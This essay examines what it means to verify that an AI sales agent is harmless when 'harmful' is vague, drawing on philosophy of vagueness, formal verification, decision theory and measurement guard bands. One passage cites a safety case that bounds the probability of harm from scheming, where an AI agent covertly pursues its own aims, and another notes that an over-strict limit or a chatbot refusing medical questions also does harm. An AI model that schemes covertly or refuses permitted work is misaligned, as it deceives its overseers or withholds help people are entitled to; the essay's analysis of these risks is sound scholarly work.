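On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had in fact detected signals reflected from the rising moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the error. Designers write both the program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and the proof only compares the program with the specification. The proof can therefore succeed even if the model leaves out the moon. Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency" than correctness, and he complains that we have no theory of how models relate to the world.

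He gives a small example of how a specification can go wrong. A user wants a program that splits a number *C* into two factors, and specifies that it must return *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. A program that always returns 1 and *C* provably meets this specification. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, when she wanted 2 and 7. She can add that neither factor may be 1, but the program might then return −1 and −14.

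Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, discusses a different gap, between an algorithm and a program running on a computer. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a running program is part of a physical process, and no proof can guarantee what a physical process will do. For example, the proof about the gate covers the rule for counting messages, but not a faulty memory chip or a phone network that delivers the same message twice.

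Ten computer scientists responded to the article with an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, saying that researchers did not claim to give absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, had claimed just that. Hoare had written that all the consequences of running a program could, in principle, be found from its text by pure deduction.

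Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thinks that researchers sometimes forget the difference between a computer and their mathematical model of it. Their theorems are about the model, and they usually can't prove that the model fits the computer. But this is true of all applied mathematics, and Barwise thinks that models of computers are better than most because we understand quite well how computers work. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter, later stated the limits of verification as strongly as Smith had. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, and that almost all software-related accidents come from unsafe requirements.

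The specification account describes exactly what the company has proved on any theory of vagueness. Someone who denies that "harmful" has a cutoff can still accept a proof that the agent never sends more than 25 messages a day. However, on this account, the company has not verified anything about harm. It should announce that its agent is "verified to send at most 25 messages a day" and defend the linking premise separately.

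That defence is harder to give than the ones Smith and Fetzer asked for. Smith points out that acting in the world gives us feedback on our models. The engineers at Thule learned about the moon when it rose, and the sales company could find duplicate messages in the phone network's records. If its agent sends 31 messages, the company can find out how often the customer's phone rang and how she slept. But if epistemicism is true, none of this will reveal that 31 is the first harmful number.

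### Magidor's case against Distribution

Epistemicists hold that nobody can know whether a borderline sentence is true, so everything we know must be definite. It would therefore be convenient if definite premises always led to definite conclusions. Distribution is the rule that if *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both definite, then *q* is definite. Williamson, supervaluationists and most degree theorists accept this rule, but Magidor argues that epistemicists should give it up. She holds that it is definite that "harmful" refers to being at least 31 messages a day. Distribution would then make it definite that 31 messages a day are harmful, but this is not definite.

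Magidor's argument for the claim about reference starts from metalinguistic safety, which tests a sentence in close cases where only the meanings of its words differ. She specifies that the facts that actually make the sentence true must stay the same in those cases. To test "31 messages are harmful", we keep the number of messages fixed and let usage vary. But the sentence "'Harmful' refers to being at least 31 messages" is true because of how people use "harmful". To test it, we have to keep usage fixed, so "harmful" keeps its meaning.

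Williamson's reply that "refers" could also have meant something different does not help. Suppose it did, and this made the sentence about 31 messages false. "Harmful" would still stand for being at least 31 messages, so the sentence "'Harmful' refers to the property of being harmful" would be false too. But everyone knows the second sentence is true, and on Williamson's theory nobody could know that if the sentence were false in a close case. So the sentence about 31 messages must be definite.

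Magidor discusses one awkward example, "The word 'frequently' is used frequently". This sentence seems borderline, but if we keep fixed how people use "frequently", its meaning cannot vary, and the sentence counts as definite under the test. She responds by weakening the test. For a sentence to be borderline, only the fact it states must stay the same in the close case, not everything that makes it true. Her argument about reference still works with this weaker condition.

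Distribution fails on Magidor's view because different sentences have different close cases, depending on what we must keep fixed.

### Chaining a proof to the linking premise

A company does not usually argue from premises about what "harmful" refers to, but Magidor has another example without such a premise. In it, two atoms are 1.05 millimetres apart and there are no other objects. "Compose" actually means being less than 1 millimetre apart, so the atoms do not compose anything, but it could easily have meant being less than 1.1 millimetres apart. Magidor supposes that people use the word so that "If there are fewer than three objects, the atoms do not compose anything" is true in every close case. It is also definite that there are fewer than three objects, because that statement contains no vague word. But in one close case, "compose" has its looser meaning and a third object occupies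 the same place as the atoms. The atoms compose something in that case, though they are no closer together, so it is borderline whether they actually do.

An argument about harm could have the same structure. Suppose that an industry code limits companies to 30 messages a day. Suppose also that if people had used "harmful" slightly differently, the code would, by sheer luck, have been different too, so that its limit would always have been one below the cutoff. Then both of these are definite:

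1. Thirty messages are within the code's limit.
2. If thirty messages are within the code's limit, they are harmless.

But it is borderline whether thirty messages are harmless. If people had used "harmful" a little more broadly, thirty messages would have been harmful, and the code's limit would have been 29. A company that checked only whether its premises were definite would wrongly infer that its conclusion was definite too.

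The company's own proof avoids this problem. Its conclusion is that the number of messages is harmless in every run, which is true partly because of how many messages each run contains. If we keep those numbers fixed, the proved premise that *n* never exceeds *N* stays true, and so does the conclusion, as long as the linking premise is true in all the same cases. The argument from the industry code fails because its first premise can become false while the number of messages stays the same. This is a reason to prove limits on what the agent does, and to be wary of arguing from its compliance with some document.

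Giving up Distribution does not undermine the three-line inference either, because that inference is about knowledge. Magidor notes that people may still know whatever they deduce from what they know. Nobody knows that "harmful" refers to being at least 31 messages, even if this is definite, and nobody would know that the industry code moved with usage. The company therefore has to show that it knows the linking premise, which takes more than showing that the premise is not borderline.

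### Combining guarantees for several components

Suppose two agents contact the same customer, and each definitely sends a harmless number of messages. On Magidor's test, the combined claim that agent A's messages are harmless and agent B's messages are harmless is then also definite. If that claim were false in a close case with all the relevant facts fixed, one half would be false there, so that half would have been borderline. But if each agent sends 25 messages, the customer receives 50, which is harmful. The company's mistake is to assume that two harmless sets of messages are harmless together, and it would make that mistake even if Distribution were true.

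Engineers often combine guarantees as probabilities. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for a company called RobotCorp. One of its claims is that harms without human malice have a probability below 1 in 20,000. This total is split equally, with 1 in 40,000 for harms from mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for harms from scheming, in which an AI agent covertly pursues aims of its own. Adding the two limits is valid even if the two kinds of harm are connected, because the probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But the teams working on mistakes and scheming must use the same standard of harm. If the mistakes team counted a day as harmful only from 36 messages, and the scheming team counted from 31, neither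 team would have limited the probability that a mistake leads to 33 messages in a day.

Redundant components can make failure much less likely. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that if two components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, both fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*². Two independent gates that each fail on one day in 1,000 would both fail on the same day once in a million days. This calculation covers broken gates but not a badly chosen limit. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that *N* is too high, adding a second gate with the same *N* leaves that chance at 1 in 100, because both gates would allow the same harmful messages.

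### Young's argument that nobody can specify harm completely

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that it is impossible to specify harm completely for any system if something outside its specification defines what harm is. The argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether a case is harmful, and let *S* be the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures how uncertain we are about *O* before we look at the specification. The mutual information *I*(*O*; *S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that whenever *H*(*O*) is greater than zero,

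*I*(*O*; *S*) < *H*(*O*).

The specification therefore always leaves some uncertainty about harm. In a later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young derives the theorem from the assumption that harm is external and the data processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add information about where the data came from.

The data processing inequality only puts an upper bound on *I*(*O*; *S*). It does not rule out a specification that removes all the uncertainty about *O*, so the assumption that harm is external has to rule that out. If "external" just means that usage outside the specification determines what harm is, the assumption is too weak. Suppose that every daily message count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and let *S* be the verdict that a written limit gives on the day's count. With the cutoff at 31, the entropy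 of *O* is about 0.89 bits. A limit of 30 gives the right verdict on every count, so it removes all 0.89 bits. On the epistemicist view, this complete specification exists and a company could write it down by luck, but nobody can know which specification it is.

Young's argument is stronger if we read it as an argument about change. Usage can shift after the company has written its specification, and a limit that was exactly right would then no longer match the word's meaning. But this shows only that a fixed specification may become incomplete, not that it was incomplete at the start.

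The company also does not need a complete specification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an incomplete specification is not necessarily unsafe. Whether it is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and what the system can do. A limit of 25 misclassifies the counts from 26 to 30, but it never allows harm.

Young proposes the ratio *I*(*O*; *S*)/*H*(*O*) as a measure of how well a system is aligned. In the message example, a limit of 25 scores about 0.71 and a limit of 35 scores about 0.77, even though the higher limit lets the agent send 31 to 35 messages. The ratio treats needless strictness and permitted harm as the same kind of error, so it can favour the more dangerous limit.

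Young suggests estimating the entropy of harm from how much people disagree about examples. If people who know all the facts disagree about whether 30 messages are harmful, an epistemicist would say that the disagreement measures their ignorance. On a supervaluationist view, there may be no truth about whether the messages are harmful for *O* to represent. Young also recommends supplementing software rules with hardware that physically limits an agent's speed, force or reach, like a circuit breaker. An agent cannot persuade such a device to let it exceed the limit, but someone still has to decide how much force is harmless.

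### Harm in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving AI systems quantitative guarantees, each built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that people can audit. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and the specification, so the proposal fits the specification account.

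The world model partly answers Smith's and Fetzer's objections. Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If the sales company cannot rule out that the phone network delivers messages twice, it can assume that the network always does. A limit of 12 sent messages then guarantees that the customer receives at most 24. The company still needs a reason to think that 24 messages are harmless.

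Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as an example of a safety specification, that a system should never do anything that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They admit that harm and causation are difficult to formalise, and refer to existing attempts. One body of work tries to define harm with causal models, which represent how changing one thing would change others. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives a practical reason for this work: the proposal for the EU's AI Act contained more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful". It also repeats the complaint that philosophers' attempts to explain harm are "a mess".

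*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal measure of this kind. It takes a baseline decision *d*₀ that led to a harmless outcome and calculates the expected outcome if the agent had chosen *d*₁ instead. The outcome *Y* is either *y*₀ (harmless) or *y*₁ (the alternative). For the sales agent, the baseline might be to send nothing, and the measure would then give the probability that sending 30 messages turns a harmless day into a harmful one. But someone must first decide which days count as *y*₁, including whether a customer losing twenty minutes of sleep is enough. The measure helps establish whether the agent caused an outcome, and it takes the line between harmless and harmful outcomes as given.

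Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, because any single one may be inadequate. The company could consider every cutoff from 26 to 36 and treat the eleven as equally likely. A limit of 30 would permit harm on five of them, so the company would report a 5 in 11 probability that its limit is too high. To an epistemicist, this is the probability that the limit permits harm given the one true cutoff, which nobody can know. A supervaluationist can use the same eleven cutoffs, but as equally acceptable ways of making "harmful" precise. They would say that the limit permits harm on five of them and that there is no further fact to be uncertain about.

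In either case, the verifier can check the calculation but not whether the range should have started at 26 or whether all eleven cutoffs deserve equal weight. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the specification should express society's criteria for acceptable risk, and that people should ideally settle these criteria by deliberating together. Deliberation can lend authority to a specification, but if epistemicism is true, a group that deliberates carefully and agrees on a limit of 31 has still permitted harm.

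## Whether a margin for error justifies a stricter boundary

If a certificate of harmlessness requires knowledge, the margin-for-error principle seems to tell the company where to put its limit. Nobody can know that a count just inside the true line is harmless, so the company should keep some distance from the line. With *m* for the width of the margin, the argument runs:

1. The company has verified that its agent does no harm only if it knows that *N* messages a day are harmless.
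2. It knows this only if *N* messages would still be harmless wherever from *c* − *m* to *c* + *m* the cutoff had been.
3. *N* messages are harmless at all those cutoffs only if *N* is less than *c* − *m*.
4. Therefore the company should set *N* below *c* − *m*.

With a cutoff of 31 and a margin of 5, the limit could be at most 25, although 30 messages are harmless.

Someone who thinks that verification only compares a program with its specification will reject the first premise. But even a company that accepts all three premises need not accept the conclusion. The premises describe what the company must do to know that its agent is harmless, but they do not show that this knowledge is worth giving up five harmless messages a day. The argument needs a further premise, such as that nobody should permit what they do not know to be harmless. Goldstein's rule about permission would supply one,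 but it also requires knowledge at every order, and in the fixed-margin model that requirement rules out every message.

Speakers face a similar choice between safety and usefulness. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (Égré, Spector and colleagues, 2021) builds on Williamson's example of someone who sees a crowd but cannot count it. In the paper's example, a speaker has been to a party with 77 guests. She is certain that there were between 40 and 100, and 80% confident that there were between 60 and 80. If she may assert only what she knows, she has to give the wider range, but this doesn't show which numbers she thinks are likely. The narrower range is more informative but could be wrong. Égré and colleagues recommend that she say "around 70", which conveys her best guess without ruling out 85. The company cannot do the same, because its gate program needs an exact number.

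### What the principle leaves open

The margin-for-error principle gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for knowledge. Suppose the company sets its limit at 25 messages because that is the founder's house number. Twenty-five messages would be harmless at every nearby cutoff, but the company does not know that they are harmless, because it would have set a harmful limit if the founder had lived at number 35. It may also lack this knowledge for ordinary reasons, such as never having asked how its customers sleep.

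The principle also does not specify the margin's width. It refers to "sufficiently similar" cases without defining how similar they must be, and the margin of 5 in the example is a stipulation. An engineer keeping a measured length within a tolerance can base the gap on the instrument's known error, but nobody has measured how far the meaning of "harmful" could easily have shifted. Even a company that knew the margin could not subtract it from an unknown cutoff. If it knew both *m* and *c* − *m*, it could add them to find *c*, which epistemicists say nobody can do.

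The principle also supports a laxer limit. Counts from 31 to 35 are harmful, but nobody can know this. A company that promised to block only what it knew to be harmful would set its limit at 35. The principle implies ignorance on both sides of the cutoff, and someone still has to decide whether the customer or the company should bear the resulting risk.

Whether to set a stricter boundary depends on the consequences of mistakes, which the margin for error principle doesn't consider. The width of the margin depends on how easily a word could have meant something else. If the meaning of "harmful" could have shifted as easily for text messages as for drug doses, the principle gives both the same margin relative to their scales, even though a mistake about the dose could kill someone.

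### Knowing that a low limit is safe

A defender of the argument can reply that the company never has to calculate *c* − *m*. It can know that ten messages a day are harmless without knowing where the cutoff is, just as the guest can know that more than 40 people came without counting them. On this reading, the argument supports choosing a limit so low that the company has no serious doubt that it is harmless.

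This advice is reasonable, but it leaves open how low to set the limit. In the example, 25 is the highest limit that anyone can know to be safe, and requiring each further order of knowledge lowers the limit by another five messages. A company that stops at the first order may be unable to tell that it has met the standard. If it keeps adding orders, the limit eventually falls to zero and the company has no agent.

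In practice a company would stop at a count it felt sure was safe, say 20, and so lose ten messages a day that are in fact harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how useful the messages are and how bad crossing the boundary would be.

### Setting the limit by what is at stake

The company could instead use decision theory to choose *N*. It would assign a probability to each possible cutoff and a value to each outcome, then pick the limit with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.

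Suppose the company is sure that the cutoff *c* is somewhere from 21 to 40 and thinks the middle of this range most likely. It assigns each possible cutoff a weight, rising by one at a time from 1 for 21 to 10 for 30, then falling by one at a time from 10 for 31 to 1 for 40. The weights add up to 110, so the probability that *c* is 24, for example, is 4/110.

Let each permitted message be worth *b*, and let reaching the cutoff cost *h*. If the agent sends every message it may, a limit of *N* has the expected value

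*bN* − *h* × P(*c* ≤ *N*),

where P(*c* ≤ *N*) is the probability that *N* messages are harmful. Raising the limit by one message, to *N*, gains *b* and adds an expected cost of *h* × P(*c* = *N*).

If *h* is 10*b*, a message at one of the most likely cutoffs adds an expected harm of 10*b* × 10/110, or about 0.91*b*. This is less than *b*, so every extra message is worth the risk, and the best limit up to 40 is 40. If *h* is 24*b*, the 24th message adds about 0.87*b* and the 25th about 1.09*b*, so the company should stop at 24. If *h* is 200*b*, the 21st message adds 1.82*b*, so the best limit is 20. The table gives the expected value of several limits in units of *b*.

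| Cost of harm | *N* = 20 | *N* = 24 | *N* = 25 | *N* = 30 | *N* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* = 10*b* | 20 | 23.1 | 23.6 | 25 | **30** |
| *h* = 24*b* | 20 | **21.8** | 21.7 | 18 | 16 |
| *h* = 200*b* | **20** | 5.8 | −2.3 | −70 | −160 |

The limit of 25 that came from the margin is not the best in any row. How strict the company is depends on the size of *h*. When *h* is 200*b*, it chooses a limit of 20, as would a company that insists on certainty. But the second company would also choose 20 when *h* is 10*b*, and would lose a third of the value it could have had.

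As *h* rises, the best limit stays at 40 until *h* is a little over 17*b*, then drops straight to 26. Limits from 27 to 39 are never the best, and these include 30, the highest count that is actually harmless. The middle cutoffs are the most likely, so a company that finds it worth risking those might as well go on to 40, since each further message adds less risk.

### Whether harm has a single price

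The formula subtracts all of *h* at the cutoff and nothing afterwards, so the calculation has to stop at 40. Beyond that point every message would add *b* with nothing subtracted. With *h* at 24*b*, a limit of 100 would score 76*b*, far more than the supposedly best limit of 24 scores.

Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, raises a related difficulty for epistemicists. If there is an exact point in an embryo's development when it becomes wrong to end its life to save a cat, then a microscopic change separates a permissible act from an impermissible one. If we thought the moral difference between the two acts was huge, we may have to revise that opinion. Similarly, the 31st message of the day disturbs the customer about as much as the 30th. It is hard to see why the 31st should carry a penalty of 200 times a message's value just because the word "harmful" begins to apply.

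A promise could make crossing *c* morally significant. Williams (not Williamson) points out in *Indeterminate Oughts* that people can turn almost any vague word into a moral matter by using it in a promise or contract, such as one to install a water pipe safely. If the sales company has promised never to send a harmful number of messages, it breaks its promise at exactly *c*, and its customers may regard that as a serious wrong in itself.

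Without such a promise, a loss that builds up gradually is more realistic. Suppose each message from the cutoff onwards causes a loss of *k*. The *N*th message then has an expected loss of *k* × P(*c* ≤ *N*), and the company should keep raising the limit while this is less than *b*. The best limit is 28 if *k* is 3*b* and 24 if *k* is 10*b*. The calculation no longer has to stop at 40, and the limit falls gradually as *k* rises.

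The company could even leave *c* out. It could estimate how much sleep and attention the customer loses to each further message, and stop when the next one would do more damage than good. It would not need an opinion about where harm begins, but it could not claim to have verified that its agent was harmless.

### Credences about a number nobody can know

A credence is a degree of confidence, expressed as a probability. Epistemicists can in principle accept credences about *c*, since people can have sensible degrees of confidence about facts they will never discover, such as whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died. Williams observes that if epistemicism is true, doubt about a borderline case is ordinary uncertainty with an unusual source, and the right rule for ordinary uncertainty applies to it.

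Linguists already work with probabilities of this kind. Égré and colleagues describe models in which "tall" means "taller than *t*", and the speaker and listener each have a probability distribution over *t*. In one of these models, by Frazee and Beaver, the threshold is a value that cannot be known in principle or in practice. These models help explain what people convey by calling someone tall, but a company could not use them to calculate the probability that harm begins at exactly 31 messages.

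The harder question is where the weights come from. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 70% probability too often will learn of the mistake from the weather, but the company will never learn what the cutoff was, so it cannot correct its weights by experience. Philosophers often connect credences with dispositions to bet, as *Indeterminacy and Triviality* does in discussing whether someone is tall, but nobody could ever settle a bet on *c*. Surveys of how people use "harmful" are some evidence, though nobody has a formula for deriving a cutoff from usage.

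To check how much the weights matter, suppose the company had treated all twenty cutoffs as equally likely. Each message from the 21st to the 40th would then add an expected harm of *h*/20. The best limit would still be 40 when *h* is 10*b* and 20 when *h* is 200*b*, but it would fall from 24 to 20 when *h* is 24*b*. The weights therefore matter most when the stakes are moderate. A company whose mistakes would be disastrous only needs to decide which cutoffs are possible.

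A company can also be uncertain without having precise credences. Williams mentions suspending judgement and having a range of credences. A company that suspends judgement about *c* has no probabilities to put into the formula. One that considers both the peaked weights and the equal weights reasonable gets two answers when *h* is 24*b*, and may have to accept both 20 and 24.

It is also unclear whether the uncertainty concerns facts or values. Williams imagines an outcome worth 1 if some condition holds and 0 if it does not, where it is borderline whether the condition holds. If we treat this as factual uncertainty and divide our credence evenly, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5, so a guaranteed 0.8 is better. If it is uncertainty about what has value, Williams thinks we should leave it out of the calculation. The outcome is then worth either 1 or 0, and we do not know whether it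 is better than 0.8. He is inclined to think that vagueness in moral rules leads to factual uncertainty if epistemicism is true, but he knows of no compelling argument for either answer.

The company could therefore use its formula with some confidence if it is unsure what the word "harmful" applies to. It has less reason for confidence if it is unsure how badly it may treat people. Sepielli (2010), in *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'*, would let it use expected value in both cases. He argues against doing whatever is most likely to be right, because that ignores how serious a mistake would be. The example supports his argument. There is a 91% probability that the cutoff is above 24, in which case a limit of 24 is better than a limit of 20. But when *h* is 200*b*, the remaining 9% lowers the expected value of the higher limit from 24*b* to 5.8*b*.

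The company must also compare *h* with *b*, and it may be just as unclear how many useful messages are worth one bad evening. Williams discusses Ruth Chang's view of such comparisons. Someone torn between giving to an arts charity and to a charity for the homeless remains torn if one of them would receive an extra penny. If she had thought the two options equally good, she would have chosen the one with the extra penny. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, propose that an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility relative to some permissible preference. If the company may reasonably put *h* anywhere from 20*b* to 60*b*, then on the original weights it may choose any limit from 21 to 25, and it can rule out a limit of 30 without settling on an exact value for *h*.

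### What rival theories would do with the same range

Dunaway found that maximising expected moral value gives different results on different theories of vagueness. A puzzle in *Decision making under indeterminacy* (Williams 2013) shows why. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine. Omega will come out, and it is borderline whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha can give up a last party now to make Omega rich.

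If the machine instead gave Alpha an even chance of surviving, he could compare expected values. With the paper's numbers, these are 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so he should invest. If the prize were small enough, refusing would be better. Williams expects Alpha to have a tipping point like this in the borderline case too if epistemicism is true. The sales company also has one, where a rise in *h* makes its best limit drop from 40 to 26.

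Supervaluationists can work out the best limit separately for each acceptable way of making "harmful" precise. When *h* is 24*b*, the best limit for a cutoff of *c* is *c* − 1. Under a rule that Brian Weatherson calls Caprice, an action is permissible if it is best on at least one of these precise meanings, so the company may choose any limit from 20 to 39. Williams adds a rule called Randomize, under which people choose at random, and the chance of choosing each option equals the share of precise meanings on which it is best. If the weights measure these shares, the company would choose a limit above 24 about 86% of the time. Isaac Levi's approach is to choose the permissible option with the best worst case, which here is a limit of 20.

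A company that follows Caprice has to be consistent over time. Williams discusses a case in which Alpha makes an investment and then sells it back for half what he paid. Each step is best under some way of settling whether he is Omega, but the two together leave him worse off than doing nothing. The company would make the same mistake by paying to raise its limit on Monday and to lower it again on Tuesday.

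Other theories change the rule for counting a loss. A company could count a loss of *h* when *N* messages are harmful, or when it is *true* that they are harmful. In classical logic and semantics these are the same rule, but Williams shows that they differ if borderline statements are neither true nor false, or are both. Under the second rule, someone who thinks borderline statements lack a truth value counts no loss until 40 messages, the first clearly harmful number, and so chooses 39. Someone who thinks they are both true and false counts the loss from 21 messages and chooses 20. If truth comes in degrees, the loss can grow with the degree to which *N* messages are harmful.

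| Theory and rule | Best limit if *h* = 24*b* |
|---|---|
| Epistemicism, maximising expected value | 24 |
| Degrees of truth, with P(*c* ≤ *N*) as the degree | 24 |
| Supervaluationism with Caprice | any from 20 to 39 |
| Supervaluationism with Levi's rule | 20 |
| Borderline statements neither true nor false | 39 |
| Borderline statements both true and false | 20 |

The last two rows depend on the wording of the rule. If the company instead had to pay *h* unless it is true that the messages are harmless, the two answers would swap. Epistemicists and degree theorists reach the same number, but epistemicists take it to mean that a limit of 24 has a 9% chance of permitting harm, while degree theorists take it to mean that 24 messages are certainly harmful to a small degree.

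Epistemicists and supervaluationists can also give different answers when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the records make it equally likely that a customer received 30 messages or 50. On the original weights, an epistemicist is 50% confident that 30 messages are harmful, and so 75% confident that the customer suffered harm. According to a principle from Williams in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, our degree of belief in a claim should equal the average of its truth values across possible scenarios, weighted by how likely we think each scenario is. A supervaluationist who applies this principle to each precise meaning separately gets 100% on the meanings that make 30 messages harmful and 50% on the others, and has no reason to average the two figures.

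One simple case favours a stricter limit without appeal to margins. Williams imagines that he has promised to bring something blue, and can bring either a clearly blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. Surely he should bring the spoon, but he finds it unclear how theories that treat borderline statements as neither true nor false, or as both true and false, can explain this. Similarly, if 20 messages a day sell as much as 24 do, the company should choose 20. Epistemicists can explain this easily, because the four extra messages risk harm and bring no benefit.

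### When refusing also does harm

So far we have counted only the company's loss when the gate blocks a message. The customer can lose too, for example if the message would have warned her about a failed payment before her insurance lapsed. Suppose the customer and the company each lose *b* when a message is blocked, so that permitting it is worth 2*b*. If *h* is still 24*b*, the best limit up to 40 rises from 24 to 40. If the harm is instead gradual, which is more realistic, and each message past the cutoff does 10*b* of harm, the best limit rises only from 24 to 26. In both cases a stricter limit is no longer the cautious choice. Nor is it cautious for a chatbot to refuse to answer medical questions, for the same reason.

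Sometimes the safe range has a vague boundary on each side. Suppose a clinic uses the agent to remind patients with a serious eye infection to put in their drops, and too few reminders endanger their sight. Let 22 reminders a day be the smallest number that is enough, and let 31 again be the smallest number that is harmful. With a margin of 5 around both cutoffs, nobody can know that a number below 27 is enough or that a number above 25 is harmless. So although the nine numbers from 22 to 30 are all safe, nobody can know that any of them is.

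A clinic that permitted only what it knew to be safe could not choose any number of reminders. But it has to choose, since sending none is also a choice, and a dangerous one. Williams says that a theory of what we ought to do when we lack crucial information is meant to give advice we can carry out. We can follow the advice to "do either" but not to "do neither." Weighing the two risks can at least give the clinic an answer. If the two mistakes are equally bad and equally likely at a given distance from the true line, the clinic should send about 26 reminders, halfway between the two boundaries.

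### Reasoning as if there were an exact line

The calculation treats each count as either harmful or harmless, and so does the gate, which must send or refuse each message. Mosdell (2020), in *When to think like an epistemicist*, gives what he calls a backhanded defence of epistemicism. He argues that its formal commitments, including a sharp boundary between bald and non-bald men, result from good practical reasoning rather than metaphysical necessity. On this view, a company that has to set a limit may be right to reason as if harm began at an exact number, whether or not it does.

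This supports a precise limit but weakens the case for a margin. The reason for staying five messages below the line was that the line was hidden and the company's belief about it could easily have been false. If the company adopts a line only to make a decision, it knows where the line is and has no hidden boundary to avoid. It might still choose a low number to protect its customers, but it would have to justify that choice by how much harm it expects messages to do.

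It is also less clear what the weights would measure if the company only reasons as if there were a cutoff. In *Vagueness as Indecision*, Williams (2016) explores the idea that being uncertain whether a borderline thing is red, large or good is being uncertain whether to treat it that way. The weights might then express how strongly the company is drawn to treating each count as the first harmful one. If so, choosing a limit of 24 settles the company's indecision, and no fact about *c* could make the choice wrong. For an epistemicist, however, 24 would be too high if the cutoff were 22, even if the company had reasoned perfectly and nobody could detect the mistake.

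## Stricter limits in measurement, toxicology and software verification

The margin-for-error principle gives a reason to stay below the cutoff for "harmful" but doesn't determine how far below. Engineers and toxicologists also set strict limits inside looser ones, and they have methods for choosing the distance between the two. An inspector rejects some parts that measure slightly less than the maximum size. A food regulator takes a dose that left rats unharmed and divides it by a hundred. A verification program may raise an alarm about a machine that only just stays safe. The sales company might hope to borrow one of these methods.

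### Guard bands in measurement

Suppose that a drawing requires a metal shaft to be at most 20 mm thick. Nobody doubts the figure of 20. The doubt is about the shaft, because a shaft that measures 19.99 mm may really be 20.01 mm thick. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, calls the specified maximum the tolerance limit, *T*, and the highest reading that an inspector accepts the acceptance limit, *A*. Inspectors who want to accept fewer bad parts put *A* below *T*. The gap between the two is a guard band of width *w*, so

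*A* = *T* − *w*.

The width is usually a multiple of the standard uncertainty *u*, a standard deviation that describes how far the true value may lie from the reading.

ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017), last confirmed in 2023, sets the current international rule for machined parts. India adopted the same text in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023). Unless the parties agree otherwise, a supplier must be at least 95% sure that a part meets its specification. If errors are normally distributed and small compared with the permitted range, the guard band is 1.65*u* wide. With an uncertainty of 0.02 mm, the band for the shaft is 0.033 mm and the acceptance limit is 19.967 mm. A shaft with exactly that reading has a 5% chance of being too thick. Earlier editions used a band of 2*u*, which reduced that chance to 2.3% but made suppliers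 reject more good parts.

In one OIML example, a factory makes resistors that must have a resistance between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms. One in ten falls outside that range. The factory tests them with a meter whose standard uncertainty (*u*) is 0.04 ohms, and accepts only readings from 1,499.82 to 1,500.18. Out of a hundred resistors, it accepts 83 good ones and 1 bad one, and rejects 9 bad ones and 7 good ones. The guard band here is 0.02 ohms, only half of *u*. In another example, a maker of ball bearings wants at most 0.1% of its output to be faulty bearings that pass inspection, which requires a band of 1.3*u*. The width therefore depends on the instrument and on how many mistakes of each kind the manufacturer will tolerate, which OIML describes as a business or policy decision.

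A guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, and whose radar has an uncertainty of 2%, should wait for a reading of about 107 km/h. Under the rule in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, uncertainty counts against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier who wants to prove that the shaft is thin enough needs a reading of at most 19.967 mm, and a customer who wants to prove that it is too thick needs at least 20.033 mm. Between those readings, neither can prove their claim, so a reseller may be unable to certify the shaft to the next buyer or return it to the supplier.

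In the harm case, the known and unknown quantities are reversed. The gate program has an exact count of the messages the agent has sent, but nobody knows the harm threshold. The chance that a count is below a threshold can be the same whichever of the two is uncertain, so the arithmetic doesn't change. The expected-value calculation gave weights to possible thresholds from 21 to 40, with the highest weights at 30 and 31. Under those weights, a company that had to be 95% sure its limit was harmless could permit 22 messages, with a 2.7% risk of harm, but not 23, with a 5.5% risk. A customer who had to prove harm to the same standard would need to have received at least 38.

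The rule about who bears the uncertainty carries over well because it concerns fairness between two parties, and it works just as well if neither can ever learn the truth. It also gives a reason for holding a company that certifies its own agent to 22 rather than 38.

The width is harder to justify, because the company has no better measurement of *c* to check it against. A factory can check its figure for *u* by measuring some resistors again with a much better meter, and it can widen the band if too many turn out bad. It can also buy a more precise instrument, which makes the band less important. In one of OIML's calculations, an instrument five times as precise cuts the share of good parts that inspection rejects from about 1.5% to 0.07%.

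Mistakes about a limit also do not average out across customers. If a factory accepts one bad resistor in a hundred, the other ninety-nine buyers are unaffected. But if the company's limit is above the cutoff, every customer who receives the full number of messages is harmed, every day. A 2.7% risk that the limit is too high is therefore quite different from harming 2.7% of customers.

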